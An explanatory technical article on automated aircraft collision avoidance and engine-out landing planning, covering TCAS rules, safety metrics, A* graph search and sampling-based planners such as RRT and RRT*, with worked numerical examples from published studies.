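# Path planners and learned policies for real-time aircraft avoidance: predictability, verification and performance

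## How aircraft avoidance decisions are made and judged

Aircraft avoidance means changing an aircraft's path in time to miss other traffic or terrain, or to reach a safe landing place in an emergency. An automatic system can either search for a path after the conflict or emergency has appeared, or apply a rule that engineers settled before take-off. That rule may be a list of hand-written conditions, a table of numbers or a neural network. Airliners have carried a system of hand-written rules since 1990. Much of the newer work tries to improve on that system or to protect aircraft it does not suit, such as drones.

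### An encounter with a minute left

Suppose two aircraft are flying level near 8,000 ft, one 100 ft above the other, and approaching head-on at 120 knots each. Stroeve and Kroon (2025) simulated head-on meetings at this height and speed in *Including intent in detect-and-avoid systems for remotely piloted aircraft systems*. The gap shrinks by 4 nautical miles a minute, so the aircraft are that far apart one minute before they pass. The system on the lower aircraft must choose a turn, a climb, a descent, or no manoeuvre for now. Waiting is a serious option because needless alerts distract crews and, over time, lead pilots to distrust the equipment.

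The aircraft making the decision is the *ownship* and the aircraft it must avoid is the *intruder*. The *state* is the set of numbers that describes the situation at one moment: relative position, heights, speeds, headings, and often the instruction already in force. An *action* is one of the available manoeuvres. A *planner* is an algorithm that searches during flight for a path or manoeuvre from the current state. A *policy* is a fixed rule that gives an action for every possible state.

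Engineers often model the problem as a *Markov decision process* (MDP), in which the next state depends only on the present state and action. *A Survey on Reinforcement Learning in Aviation Applications* (Razzaghi, Tabrizian and colleagues, 2022) defines an MDP by its states, its actions, the probability P(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′, a reward r at each step, and a discount factor γ that sets how much later rewards count. The best policy is the one with the highest expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … In collision avoidance, a near-collision carries a large penalty and an alert a small one, so a policy scores badly if it always alerts or never does. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) estimates that an adequate model of the two-aircraft problem has up to 10 million states.

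Planners and policies also differ in how they treat future information. *Analysis of open-loop and closed-loop planning for aircraft collision avoidance* (Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer, 2011) distinguishes *open-loop* planning, which fixes a whole course of action without considering how later observations might change it, from *closed-loop* planning, which takes into account the ability to react. If the intruder is equally likely to hold its height or start down, an open-loop calculation compares "climb now" with "descend now" by averaging each over the two possibilities. A closed-loop calculation can also consider waiting five seconds to see what the intruder does, then moving the right way. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) shows a simplified optimal policy that, when both aircraft are level and at nearly the same height, waits until the intruder's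 direction becomes clear. Recomputing an open-loop plan every second narrows the difference but does not remove it, because each new plan is still computed without accounting for information that will arrive later.

### How the time runs down

By the time two aircraft are a minute from collision, two earlier layers of protection have usually failed. The first, strategic separation, consists of airspace design and flight planning, such as assigning odd altitudes to eastbound aircraft and even ones to westbound aircraft. *Review of Conflict Resolution Methods for Manned and Unmanned Aviation* (Ribeiro, Ellerbroek and Hoekstra, 2020) places strategic changes more than 20 minutes before aircraft would lose their required separation, and sometimes before departure. The second, tactical separation, continues until about 3 to 5 minutes before that loss. In this layer a controller, or a pilot watching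 the traffic, alters a small part of the route. Airliners at this stage must typically stay 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 ft apart vertically, so they can lose separation and still be far from colliding. Collision avoidance is the last layer. It acts mostly in the final minute, and its only aim is to keep the aircraft from hitting each other.

The boundaries between these layers are less clear for drones. Drones have no agreed separation distance, and Ribeiro and colleagues note that some researchers use values as small as 50 m. At that distance, a drone that has lost separation is already close to a collision. For larger remotely piloted aircraft, a *detect-and-avoid* system covers both the tactical and the last layer. In Stroeve and Kroon's simulations, a path planner began giving guidance about 190 seconds before the original closest approach, and the table-based ACAS Xu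 about 100 seconds before.

Acting earlier leaves more room to manoeuvre, but a conflict predicted far ahead is more likely to be a false alarm because small unexpected changes in speed and heading add up. The prediction also depends on how the system extends each aircraft's track. A *state-based* projection draws a straight line from current position and velocity, so it misses any turn in the flight plan. An *intent-based* projection uses the planned waypoints, which aircraft must share, and it also becomes inaccurate once aircraft leave their plans to avoid one another.

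Engine failure in a single-engine aircraft is the other time-critical case. Suppose the engine stops 3,000 ft above the ground and the aircraft glides at 65 knots, moving 9 ft forward for each foot of height it loses. In still air it can cover about 4.4 nautical miles and has roughly four minutes, minus any time used for turns. The state now includes height, position, heading and wind, and the actions include the choice of landing place. Terrain does not manoeuvre, so the largest uncertainty of a traffic encounter is absent and a complete path computed at the start is more useful. But the aircraft cannot climb to correct a mistake. A path that arrives too low fails, and one that arrives too high needs extra turns that the remaining height may not allow.

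### TCAS, the rule-based baseline

Airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) for the last layer of avoidance. Once a second, it sends radio signals to the transponders of nearby aircraft and uses their replies to estimate each aircraft's range, bearing and altitude. It advises only climbs, descents and limits on vertical speed, because its bearing estimates are generally too coarse to show whether a left or a right turn would help.

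The first step is to decide whether a threat exists. TCAS projects both aircraft along straight lines and computes *tau*, the range divided by the closing speed, which approximates the time to closest approach. According to a booklet by the US aviation regulator, the FAA, a tau of 40 seconds between 5,000 and 10,000 ft triggers a traffic advisory, which tells the crew to look for the intruder. A tau of 25 seconds triggers a *resolution advisory*, an instruction to make a specific manoeuvre. The aircraft must also be about to reach the same altitude or already be within a set height of each other.

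Plain tau fails when one aircraft slowly approaches another, because the range can become very small while the computed time stays long. TCAS therefore uses a modified tau, (r² − D²) / (r × closing speed), where r is the range and D is a fixed distance. This value falls to zero at range D however slowly the aircraft are closing.

TCAS then chooses between climbing and descending. It projects a standard climb and a standard descent, each with a 5-second pilot delay followed by an acceleration of 0.25 g to 1,500 ft/min. In the head-on encounter, with 25 seconds left, either manoeuvre would move the ownship about 460 ft. The intruder is 100 ft above, so TCAS selects the descent, which gives 560 ft of separation, compared with only 360 ft for a climb through the intruder's altitude.

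The last step is to find the weakest advisory that gives enough vertical separation, which is 350 ft at this altitude. "Do not climb" would leave the aircraft only 100 ft apart, so the crew is told to descend. An aircraft that is already climbing or descending may need a weaker advisory. *The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System* (Kuchar and Drumm, 2007) gives the example of an aircraft descending at 1,000 ft/min that only needs to slow its descent to 500 ft/min. If the intruder were 100 ft higher, the advisory would be "don't descend", and if it were 200 ft higher, the advisory would be "climb".

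All of this depends on the projections being accurate. If the intruder in the head-on case starts descending at 1,000 ft/min as the advisory sounds, the 560 ft separation shrinks to about 145 ft unless TCAS revises its advice. Pilots also often respond differently than TCAS assumes. In radar monitoring around Boston in 2005 and 2006, only 13% of responses to climb advisories were as prompt and strong as assumed. In 63% of cases the pilots moved the right way but too slowly or gently, and in 24% they moved the opposite way, in some cases probably because they could see the intruder.

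A collision over Überlingen, Germany, in 2002 exposed the weakness. A controller told a Russian airliner to descend while its TCAS was advising a climb, and the crew followed the controller. The crew of the other aircraft, a DHL cargo jet, followed their own TCAS advisory and also descended. The two aircraft collided about 35 seconds after the advisories, killing 71 people. TCAS can reverse an advisory, but the unit on the Russian aircraft was responsible for doing so. Its projection was still based on the climb it had advised, so it showed adequate separation until the last few seconds. Giving the DHL aircraft priority would probably not have helped, because a separate rule forbade reversals between aircraft less than 100 ft apart in height.

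Eurocontrol, the European air navigation organisation, sponsored a correction to the TCAS logic. MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2018) dates the proposal to 2004, and the revised standard appeared in June 2008. Kuchar and Drumm report simulations of encounters in which one of two equipped aircraft ignores its advisory, and the results help explain the delay. Where the correction made any difference, it increased vertical separation in 92% of encounters and prevented a near-collision in 22%, but in 2% it caused a near-collision that the old logic would have avoided. Katz and colleagues note more generally that TCAS consists of many interacting if-then rules, and that changing one can shift collision risk and alert rates in ways that are hard to predict, so even small changes need extensive analysis.

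Meanwhile, the traffic has changed. The Boston monitoring recorded one resolution advisory for every 116 flight hours, many between aircraft passing safely under visual procedures. Reducing alerts would require looser thresholds, which can reduce safety in other situations. This problem was a large part of the case for ACAS X, which replaces the hand-written rules with a table optimised before flight.

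### Measuring safety

Collisions are too rare to count, so researchers count *near mid-air collisions* (NMACs), in which two aircraft come within 500 ft horizontally and 100 ft vertically of each other. Katz and colleagues cite an estimate that fewer than one in ten NMACs would be a collision.

*Loss of well clear* is a breach of the larger separation that an aircraft should keep before collision avoidance becomes necessary. For en-route traffic that broadcasts its position, Stroeve and Kroon use the standard definition, which requires all three of these conditions at once: a projected horizontal miss distance of 4,000 ft or less, a modified tau of 35 seconds or less, and a vertical separation of 450 ft or less. In the head-on example, the aircraft lose well clear when they are about 2.5 nautical miles apart, some 38 seconds before they would meet. A system can therefore allow frequent losses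 of well clear but few NMACs.

The *risk ratio* is the probability of an NMAC with the avoidance system divided by the probability without it. Suppose that 1,000 of 100,000 simulated encounters end in an NMAC when no aircraft manoeuvres. The system prevents 980 of these, but its manoeuvres cause 30 new ones in encounters that would have passed safely. That leaves 50 NMACs, so the risk ratio is 50/1,000, or 0.05. The ratio doesn't show that the system caused 30 of those 50. The FAA says that TCAS induces some NMACs while preventing many more.

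Risk ratios depend heavily on which aircraft respond to advisories. For two TCAS-equipped aircraft in European airspace, Kuchar and Drumm report a ratio of about 0.02 when both pilots follow their advisories and 0.23 when one does not. A ratio above 1 means that the system adds risk, and their simulations of the Global Hawk drone suggest that long delays between advisory and response could push it that high. The ratio also depends on the simulated encounters, which usually come from a statistical model of real traffic, so results from different studies can be compared only if the studies used similar encounters.

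### Four tests for comparing methods

The first criterion is performance, which includes more than the risk ratio. A system that ordered a sharp turn whenever it detected another aircraft might have few NMACs but still be useless. Performance also includes alert rates, extra distance flown and, in an emergency, the share of flights that reach a usable landing place.

Predictability needs dividing, because a system can have one kind and lack another:

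- Repeatability: the same input always gives the same output.
- Bounded computing time: an answer always arrives before a known deadline.
- Small response to small changes: a slight difference in the measurements does not turn a climb into a descent.
- Anticipation: pilots, controllers and other aircraft can foresee what the system will do.

TCAS does well on repeatability and timing because its rules are deterministic and it examines a short list of standard manoeuvres. It does less well on small changes, since any choice between climbing and descending has a boundary where a few feet of altitude reverse the decision. Its broad steps are easy to teach, which helps people anticipate what it will do, but the FAA's booklet omits the numerous special conditions as beyond its scope.

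Expert effort is the human work of writing a method's rules, modelling aircraft and traffic, setting cost or reward functions, and tuning all of these until the method behaves acceptably. The effort of repeating this work for a new aircraft type or denser airspace matters as much as the initial effort.

Verifiability is how much engineers can establish about a system's behaviour before anyone relies on it. Simulation tests only a sample of the possible encounters. The designers of TCAS ran millions of simulations during development, but the flaw in its reversal rules was discovered in service. *Formal verification* proves that a stated property holds for every input in a stated range, though only under the assumptions of the proof.

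## Searching a graph of manoeuvres with A*

A* (said "A star") is an algorithm that finds the route with the lowest total penalty through a graph, a set of points and the links between them. Peter Hart, Nils Nilsson and Bertram Raphael published it in 1968. To use it for an aircraft, engineers must first turn continuous flight into a graph. Each *node* is a situation the aircraft could be in, such as a position, heading and time, and each *edge* is a short piece of flight from one node to the next.

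Stroeve and Kroon build the graph from 10-second steps. At each node the aircraft can turn 20° left, continue straight or turn 20° right, and at 120 knots it then flies 617 m to the next node. Their system checks for conflicts up to 180 seconds, or 18 steps, ahead. Three choices per step give 3¹⁸, or about 387 million, possible sequences. A* can find the optimal path without examining most of them.

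### The search step by step

For each node n, A* adds g(n), the cost of the path from the start to n, and h(n), the *heuristic*, which estimates the cost from n to the goal. Their sum, f(n) = g(n) + h(n), estimates the cost of the best complete path through n. In Stroeve and Kroon's planner, each step costs 1 plus a risk cost that grows as the ownship gets closer to an intruder's predicted position. The heuristic is the straight-line distance to the goal, counted in steps, and does not include risk.

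The search is a short loop:

1. Put the start node in a queue of open nodes.
2. Take out the node with the lowest f.
3. If that node is the goal, stop and trace the path back to the start.
4. Otherwise *expand* it: create the nodes that a left turn, no turn and a right turn lead to, compute f for each, and add them to the queue.
5. Go back to step 2.

If two routes lead to the same node, A* keeps the cheaper one.

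Suppose the goal is 18 steps straight ahead and there is no traffic. A few of the nodes near the start then have these values:

| Moves so far | g | h | f |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 1 | 17.00 | 18.00 |
| Left | 1 | 17.06 | 18.06 |
| Left, left | 2 | 16.32 | 18.32 |
| Left, left, left | 3 | 15.90 | 18.90 |

Every node on the straight line has an f of 18 and every other node has a higher f, so the search goes directly to the goal. It expands 18 nodes and creates 54.

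If an intruder would meet the ownship head-on after about 55 seconds, and flying through that point adds a risk cost of 3, the search still follows the straight line for five steps. The next straight node has an f of 21, so it moves back in the queue and the search returns to earlier nodes, where a turn adds little to f. One way round the intruder is to fly five steps at 20° to the route, one step parallel to it and five steps back. This takes the ownship 1,055 m to the side and adds only 0.6 of a step, or 6 seconds, if the last step can end early at the goal. With a remaining risk cost of 0.1, the path has a total cost of 18.7. The node reached by three left turns in a row already has a higher f, 18.9, so A* never expands it or searches the 14 million sequences that begin that way.

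The saving is still smaller than in an empty sky because h leaves out risk, so it underestimates the cost of every path that has to get past the intruder. Before A* can stop, it must expand every open node whose f is below the cost of the best path, and many of these nodes belong to detours that turn out no better. A larger underestimate makes the search take longer.

### The guarantee, and what a faster search gives up

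A heuristic is *admissible* if it never overestimates the remaining cost. With an admissible heuristic, the first path that A* returns is the lowest-cost path on the graph. To prove this, let C be the cost of that path, and suppose A* is about to return a higher-cost one instead. Since h is zero at the goal, the goal node's f is the full cost of the higher-cost path, which is more than C. But A* has not yet followed the lowest-cost path to its end, so some node n on that path is still in the queue. Its g is the cost of the lowest-cost path as far as n, and its h is no more than the cost of the rest, so f(n) is at most C. A* always takes the node with the lowest f first, so it would have taken n before the goal.

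Straight-line distance is admissible here because no path is shorter and risk costs are never negative.

Engineers can speed up the search by multiplying the heuristic by a weight w greater than 1, so that f(n) = g(n) + w·h(n). The search then favours nodes close to the goal and spends less time on alternatives near the start. By the same argument, the node waiting in the queue now has an f of at most wC, so the cost of the returned path is at most w times the minimum. Stroeve and Kroon's planner includes such a weight, but they kept it at 1.

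That bound limits the total cost of a path but does not separately limit its risk. With a weight of 1.2 in the example, it allows any path that costs up to 22.4, including one that flies straight through the intruder at a cost of 21. A weighted search would not necessarily choose that path.

Some planners also add terms to the heuristic that are not a multiple of an admissible estimate, which removes the bound. Tekaslan, Atkins and Neogi (2026), in *Plan-and-Avoid*, tried both kinds of heuristic on a gliding aircraft with one intruder crossing its path. With distance as the only heuristic, the planner took 4 seconds and its path stayed well clear. Adding terms for glide and approach direction cut the time to 1.1 seconds, but the resulting path lost well clear. This was a single constructed encounter, so it does not show how often the faster search does worse.

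### Fitting the graph to an aircraft

A path on the graph is useful only if the aircraft can fly it. Emergency landings are harder to plan, because an aircraft without engine power cannot regain lost height. *Gradient-Guided Search for Autonomous Contingency Landing Planning* (Tekaslan and Atkins, 2025) builds a graph for a Cessna 182, a small single-engine aeroplane, after total loss of thrust.

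The minimum length of an edge depends on the turn radius, because the aircraft must finish one turn before it starts the next. For turn radius R and successive course changes a and b, the edge must be at least R × (tan(a/2) + tan(b/2)) long. Tekaslan and Atkins use a radius of 3,000 ft and five choices at each node: straight ahead, or 15° or 30° to either side. The planner expands a node before it has chosen the next turn, so the edge must be long enough for the largest one. Two successive 30° turns need an edge of about 1,600 ft between them.

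The glide angle determines the aircraft's height at the end of each edge. The shallowest glide gives the most range but leaves the aircraft close to a stall in gusty air, and the maximum speed for extended flaps limits the steepest. The planner uses a target angle halfway between the two, with separate angles for turns. It also discards any node from which even the shallowest glide would fall short of the runway approach, which makes the search smaller by removing all paths that continue from that node.

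Wind changes the angles, so the planner looks them up by wind speed and relative direction. In one test, a 10-knot wind partly behind the aircraft reduced the average planned angle from 4.4° to 4.18°, which lengthened the path needed to lose the same height from 7.33 to 7.73 nautical miles.

The search state must include time because intruders move, so a point that is dangerous after 60 seconds may be empty after 90. The planner in *Plan-and-Avoid* uses intent-based projections of the other aircraft and widens the required separation to cover errors in both aircraft's positions. The allowance for an intruder is up to one nautical mile horizontally, which covers navigation error but not a change of plan.

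### Replanning, and what happens when time runs out

A planner has to run more than once because predictions go wrong. Stroeve and Kroon's system starts a new search when it predicts a conflict, or when an aircraft strays too far from its planned position or heading. Starting afresh is simple, but it discards the previous search even if little has changed.

*Incremental* algorithms reuse work from earlier searches. D* Lite, a well-known example from robotics, stores the costs from its last search and recomputes only those that a change affects. It searches backwards from the goal, so most stored costs remain valid as the vehicle moves. This works well for a ground robot that finds a corridor blocked. It is less suited to moving traffic, because a backward search needs an arrival time that is not yet known, and one turn by an intruder changes the risk costs along its whole predicted track.

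*Anytime* algorithms handle deadlines. ARA* first runs a weighted search with a large weight, which usually gives a path quickly. It then lowers the weight in stages, reusing earlier results to improve the path. If time runs out, it returns the best path so far, and the last completed weight limits how much worse that path can be than the optimal one. Plain A* has only partial paths until it reaches the goal.

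Even an anytime planner may not have found a path by the deadline. Tekaslan and Atkins therefore compute a *Dubins path* in parallel, which is a much simpler method, and the planner returns that path if the search doesn't finish in time. A Dubins path is the shortest route between two positions and headings for a vehicle with a minimum turn radius. Over longer distances it consists of a turn, a straight line and another turn, with an S-shaped extension if the aircraft has height to lose. In their tests, computing one took 0.1 seconds or less. In 108 simulated emergencies over Long Island, New York, the search finished in 75 cases with a limit of 1 second, 102 with 2 seconds and 104 with 3 seconds.

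This arrangement produces a path by a known time, but the kind of path depends on how fast the search runs. The Dubins solver does not account for people on the ground, so in the remaining four emergencies it returned a path that the aircraft could fly but that might cross a crowded area.

### Emergency landings with ground and airspace risk

The Long Island planner scores each node on four things: how well the path so far fits the ideal descent, the distance left, the direction of approach to the runway, and the population under the latest segment. It does not add up the scores of earlier segments, so it is a greedy search rather than true A* and does not guarantee an optimal path. Above 5,000 ft it leaves population out of the score, because the aircraft will fly well past the people below before it reaches the ground. An aircraft that starts much higher first circles over a thinly populated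 area to lose height.

In *Airspace-aware Contingency Landing Planning*, Tekaslan and Atkins (2026) added other air traffic and moved the tests to Washington, D.C. They divided the airspace into 9,000 cells and used one day of recorded flights to measure how busy each cell was. They also marked helicopter routes and no-fly zones. This planner does accumulate a cost, which is the time spent in risky airspace, weighted by the risk. A second in the riskiest possible airspace counts as one second, and a second in quieter airspace counts as less.

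With an admissible heuristic, this search gave optimal paths, often with no airspace risk, but it took minutes. Distance alone is a poor guide to where the traffic is, so the search had to explore many paths. Tekaslan and Atkins therefore added heuristic terms for glide, approach direction, population and the traffic in a 60° cone ahead of the aircraft. These terms can overestimate the remaining cost, so the faster planner is not guaranteed to find an optimal path.

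The later *Plan-and-Avoid* study replaced the fixed map of busy airspace with individual moving aircraft, also taken from recorded Washington traffic. All three studies used Apple M2 processors and compared the search with the lowest-risk path from a set of Dubins candidates. The times for the fixed Washington map cover only landings at the planner's first-choice site.

| Test | Simulated emergencies | Mean time | Longest time | Search compared with Dubins |
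|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long Island, ground risk | 108 | 0.7–0.9 s | 4.0 s | Mean ground risk 31% lower from 4,000 ft, 67% lower from 6,000 ft, 9% lower from 10,000 ft |
| Washington, airspace risk | 1,000 | 2.9 s | 27.7 s | Lower risk in 621 cases, higher in 95, similar in 259 |
| Washington, airspace and ground risk | 1,000 | 9.0 s | 54.7 s | Lower combined risk in 697 of 963 cases |
| Washington, moving traffic | More than 900 | 0.46 s | 4.0 s | No conflict in 60% of cases, against 50.4% |

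The search usually finds a safer path than the geometric method, sometimes by a wide margin. In one Washington case the engine failed at 8,309 ft between the arrival and departure routes. The Dubins path crossed the departing traffic and scored 79.8 seconds of airspace risk. The search's path stayed in a gap between the two flows while the aircraft lost height, and scored 0.04 seconds.

The average times are less informative, because a few searches run very long. Tekaslan and Atkins set a 3-second limit for the Washington planner, about the time a Cessna 182 needs to steady its pitch after an engine failure. The mean search time for airspace risk is just under that limit. But among first-choice landings where the two methods clearly differed, the search produced a lower-risk path within 3 seconds in only 62% of cases. With ground risk included, the figure was 36%. Looking up the population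 under each segment is slow, and on Long Island it took most of the computing time.

Success rates also depend on whether the search can try other landing sites after a failure. The Washington search could, and it failed to find any path in only 18 of the 1,000 airspace-risk cases and 30 of the combined-risk cases. In the airspace-risk test, both methods produced a path in 975 cases, but in 215 of those the search had first failed at its first-choice site. With these repeat attempts, the mean time rose to 15.8 seconds and the longest to 264 seconds, which is more than the 240 seconds or so that the aircraft in the earlier example has when gliding down from 3,000 ft. Tekaslan and Atkins suggest doing such multi-site searches before take-off and storing the resulting paths.

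The complete failures tended to occur where the aircraft could only just reach a landing site, because going around traffic uses up height and these aircraft had none to spare. The Dubins solver failed in seven other cases, where the aircraft started too close to the approach, but at least one of the two methods found a path in each of these.

With moving traffic, 40% of the search's paths still had a conflict. The study defines a conflict by distance alone, not by the time-based standard for well clear. Some conflicts were unavoidable, since all paths to a runway converge on the same final approach and another aircraft may already be there. Tekaslan and colleagues added a second stage that keeps the emergency path fixed and instructs the other aircraft to move. In simulation, this stage found a solution for all 575 conflicts, and the whole process took at most 5.7 seconds, including an assumed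 1-second radio delay. The second stage depends on the other aircraft sharing their plans and following the instructions.

These results all come from one research group and from simulated emergencies with a known, steady wind and at least one site within gliding range. The group did use a more detailed flight simulation of 200 Washington cases to check that an aircraft could fly the paths, and airspeed stayed within safe limits in winds of 7 and 15 knots.

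### What an optimal path is optimal for

Even when A*'s guarantee holds, the path it finds is optimal only among those in the graph. Stroeve and Kroon's graph has no speed changes, climbs or descents, so their planner cannot resolve a conflict by slowing the aircraft a little, even when that would be enough. This omission matters because in *Plan-and-Avoid*, a speed change alone resolved 208 of the 575 conflicts.

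The guarantee also depends on the costs. To help the Washington search finish, its designers reduced the weight on airspace risk as the aircraft neared a busy airport, and in one case the resulting path scored 39.6 seconds of risk, compared with 11.8 for the Dubins path. The guarantee depends on the predictions too, because A* is an open-loop method that chooses a whole path for one expected future.

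Adding more manoeuvres, finer steps or more variables makes the graph more realistic but much larger. For the gliding Cessna, with cells 500 ft in radius, Tekaslan and Atkins calculated an upper limit of 3.3 million states when the aircraft has 2,500 ft to lose and 26.2 million when it has 5,000 ft. The limit is about eight times higher because doubling the height doubles the gliding range, which quadruples the ground area, and also doubles the number of height layers. With a good heuristic, the search doesn't have to explore most of these states. One Long Island search from 4,000 ft explored 3,709 of a possible 844,000.

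Adding aircraft makes the search harder still, because their choices multiply. Two aircraft with three choices each have nine combinations per step, which gives about 150 quadrillion possible sequences over 18 steps. Stroeve and Kroon avoid this by planning for one aircraft at a time while holding the others' paths fixed, then repeating until the paths stop changing. The total cost never rises from one round to the next, but the final paths depend on which aircraft is planned first. Each final path has the lowest cost given the others, but a different combination of paths may have a lower total cost.

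## Planning by random sampling: RRT and Monte Carlo tree search

Unlike A*, planners based on random sampling don't need a fixed graph. A *rapidly-exploring random tree* (RRT) tries random points in the airspace and connects the useful ones into a tree to find a path to a goal. *Monte Carlo tree search* (MCTS) builds a tree of possible decision sequences and simulates their outcomes to choose the next action.

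### How RRT finds a path

Steven LaValle introduced RRT in 1998. Each node of the tree is a state that the aircraft could reach, such as a position and heading, and at the start the tree contains only the current state. Kleinbort, Solovey and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistic completeness of RRT for geometric and kinodynamic planning with forward propagation*, describe a loop that works like this for an aircraft:

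1. Pick a random state anywhere in the airspace.
2. Find the node of the tree nearest to it.
3. Steer from that node towards the random state, within the aircraft's turn and climb limits, and stop after a set maximum distance.
4. Check the new piece of flight for collisions with terrain, closed airspace or traffic.
5. If it is clear, add its end point to the tree as a new node.

The planner repeats the loop until a node lies in the goal area. It then follows the links back to the start to obtain the path.

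Suppose the maximum step is 600 m and the first random point is 5 km north-east of the aircraft. The planner adds a node 600 m to the north-east. If the second point is 4 km due north of the aircraft, the new node is closer to it than the aircraft is, so the tree grows from that node. Nodes on the tree's outer edge are usually the closest to unexplored airspace, so most samples extend the edge outwards and the tree spreads quickly.

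A point 100 m behind an aircraft is close on a map, but reaching it takes a long turn, so some planners find the nearest node by the length of the Dubins path instead of straight-line distance. They can also use that path for the steering step. If the aircraft's motion is too complicated for an exact connection, the planner can pick a random control input, such as a bank angle, simulate holding it for a random time, and add the resulting state to the tree.

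An RRT usually returns a jagged path with unnecessary detours. Running it longer does not reliably fix this, because each node keeps its original parent even when later samples open a shorter route to it. *Incremental Sampling-based Algorithms for Optimal Motion Planning* (2010) proves that RRT almost always converges to a suboptimal path.

### How RRT* improves the path

*Sampling-based Algorithms for Optimal Motion Planning* (Karaman and Frazzoli, 2011) presents RRT*, a variant of RRT that revises its links as the tree grows. When the planner adds a node, it considers every existing node within a certain radius, not just the nearest, and chooses the parent that gives the new node the best path from the start, measured by length or another chosen criterion. It then *rewires* the tree: if any of those neighbours would have a better path through the new node, the planner replaces that neighbour's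 old link.

For example, suppose the nearest node is 9 km from the start along the tree and the new node is 1 km beyond it, which gives a path of 10 km. Another neighbour is 1.5 km from the new node but 7.5 km from the start along the tree. RRT* chooses that neighbour as the parent, so the new node's path is 9 km long. A third node has a path of 11.5 km and lies 1.2 km from the new node. Rewiring it through the new node shortens its path to 10.2 km, and the path to every node further along that branch also becomes 1.3 km shorter.

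The search radius shrinks as the tree grows, which limits the number of neighbours to check. Rewiring complicates planning for aircraft because the planner must join two existing states exactly. Simulating a random control input is not enough to do this, so RRT* needs a steering method such as Dubins paths.

### Guarantees without a deadline

RRT and RRT* are *probabilistically complete*. If there is a path to the goal whose minimum clearance from obstacles is greater than zero, the probability that the tree has reached the goal approaches 1 as the number of samples grows without limit.

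Kleinbort and colleagues prove that the probability of failure after k samples is at most a·e^(−bk), where a and b are positive constants. The constant b may be tiny, which would make this bound fall slowly. The value of b depends on the length and clearance of a path that the planner has not yet found, so engineers cannot use the bound to set a time limit for a new emergency. Completeness also depends on the details of the algorithm. Kunz and Stilman showed in 2014 that one variant in the original RRT work is not probabilistically complete.

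The clearance condition is a serious restriction for a gliding aircraft, which may have no height to spare for any deviation if it can only just reach a runway. If only one exact path works, ordinary random sampling has zero probability of finding it, however long the planner runs. RRT also cannot determine that no path exists. If a search has found nothing after two seconds, the crew cannot tell whether a longer search would find a path or the runway is out of reach.

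RRT* is also *asymptotically optimal*, meaning that with probability 1 the cost of its best path converges to the lowest possible cost as the number of samples goes to infinity. Karaman and Frazzoli show that in most problems of interest, RRT* has zero probability of finding an exactly optimal path with any finite number of samples. The best path in the tree never gets worse during a run, but asymptotic optimality does not limit how far that path's cost is from the optimum when time runs out. ARA*, the anytime version of A*, does give such a limit, relative to the best path in its graph.

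The original proof of this guarantee had a gap. It relied on samples falling near successive parts of the optimal path in the right order. Solovey, Janson and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *Revisiting the Asymptotic Optimality of RRT\** that every neighbouring pair of samples can be in the right order even when the whole chain is not. Their corrected proof establishes a slightly different guarantee. For any ε between 0 and 1, the probability that the path is within a factor of 1 + ε of the optimum approaches 1 as the number of samples grows.

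It also requires a larger search radius. With n samples in d dimensions, the original radius shrinks in proportion to (log n / n)^(1/d), and the corrected one in proportion to (log n / n)^(1/(d+1)). For 10,000 samples in three dimensions, ignoring constant factors, the corrected radius is about 1.8 times the original, so the planner has nearly six times as many neighbours to check.

### How many samples a gap needs

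Suppose every route to the goal passes through a gap between two storms, and each random sample has a 1% chance of landing in it. The chance that n samples all miss is 0.99ⁿ. For a 99% chance of at least one hit, the planner needs n ≥ ln 0.01 / ln 0.99 ≈ 458.2, or 459 samples.

A single sample in the gap is not enough to complete a path. If the tree is still far away, it grows only one step towards the sample, and the new node falls short of the gap. If the nearest node is behind one of the storms, the planner discards the link because it passes through the storm. The aircraft must also enter the gap on a heading that lets it fly out the other side.

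Kleinbort and colleagues allow for this in their proof by placing a chain of small regions along a clear path and requiring samples to hit them in order. If a route needs five such hits, each with a 1% chance per sample, the planner needs 1,157 samples for a 99% chance of getting all five.

Real chains can be much longer. For a 10 km path with 500 m of clearance inside a 10 km square, and a maximum step of at least 500 m, the proof uses 100 circles with a radius of 100 m. Each sample has a 0.03% chance of landing in the next circle, so completing the chain takes about 318,000 samples on average. An RRT will normally need far fewer because it can reach the goal without landing in every circle. The proof shows that the search eventually succeeds, but its sample count is too pessimistic for estimating how long the search will take.

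Extra variables make a gap harder to hit. A random sample has a 1% chance of landing in a gap that covers a tenth of the range in each of two position coordinates. If the aircraft's height and heading must also fall within a tenth of their ranges, the chance drops to 0.01%, and the planner needs 46,050 samples for a 99% chance of at least one hit. Planners often waste fewer samples by drawing some at the goal, or by drawing only from areas where a better path is still possible.

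### Engine failures and blocked runways

Sláma (2018), in *Emergency Landing Guidance for an Aerial Vehicle with a Motor Malfunction*, meets the deadline by starting the search before the emergency. While the engine of a simulated Cessna 172 is still running, an RRT* planner grows a tree outwards from all nearby landing sites. If the engine stops, the planner takes about 80 milliseconds to connect the aircraft's current position to the tree and extract a path.

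Like D* Lite, the planner searches backwards from the goal, so the tree stays valid as the aircraft moves. Each node stores the lowest height from which an aircraft at that position and heading could glide to a landing. The planner adds up the height lost along each link, and if terrain blocks a link, it raises the required height until the path clears the terrain. Because the search computes height, each sample needs only two position coordinates and a heading, compared with the seven variables in Sláma's full aircraft model.

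Sláma tested the method on an artificial volcano and on a flight through the French Alps near Courchevel, with 40 trials for each scenario. For comparison, Sláma also ran the same planner from scratch at the moment of engine failure, with between 0.05 and 10 seconds to search. A safe landing was possible from every tested position, but these late searches sometimes failed to find one, especially when terrain blocked the direct line to the runway. In some cases a shorter search gave a better result than a longer one. Sláma reports the median and spread of the height needed for a safe landing, but not the percentage of searches that succeeded.

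The tree that grew during flight gave the best results once it was dense enough. Early in the flight it did no better than the late searches, so an engine failure soon after take-off would remain a problem. Each link took a lot of computation because the planner compared 100 combinations of turn radii to find the one that lost the least height. With the chosen settings, the planner produced only 264 nodes in a 1 km square in 30 seconds. The paths may also leave the aircraft with spare height, which the pilot or a later processing step must deal with.

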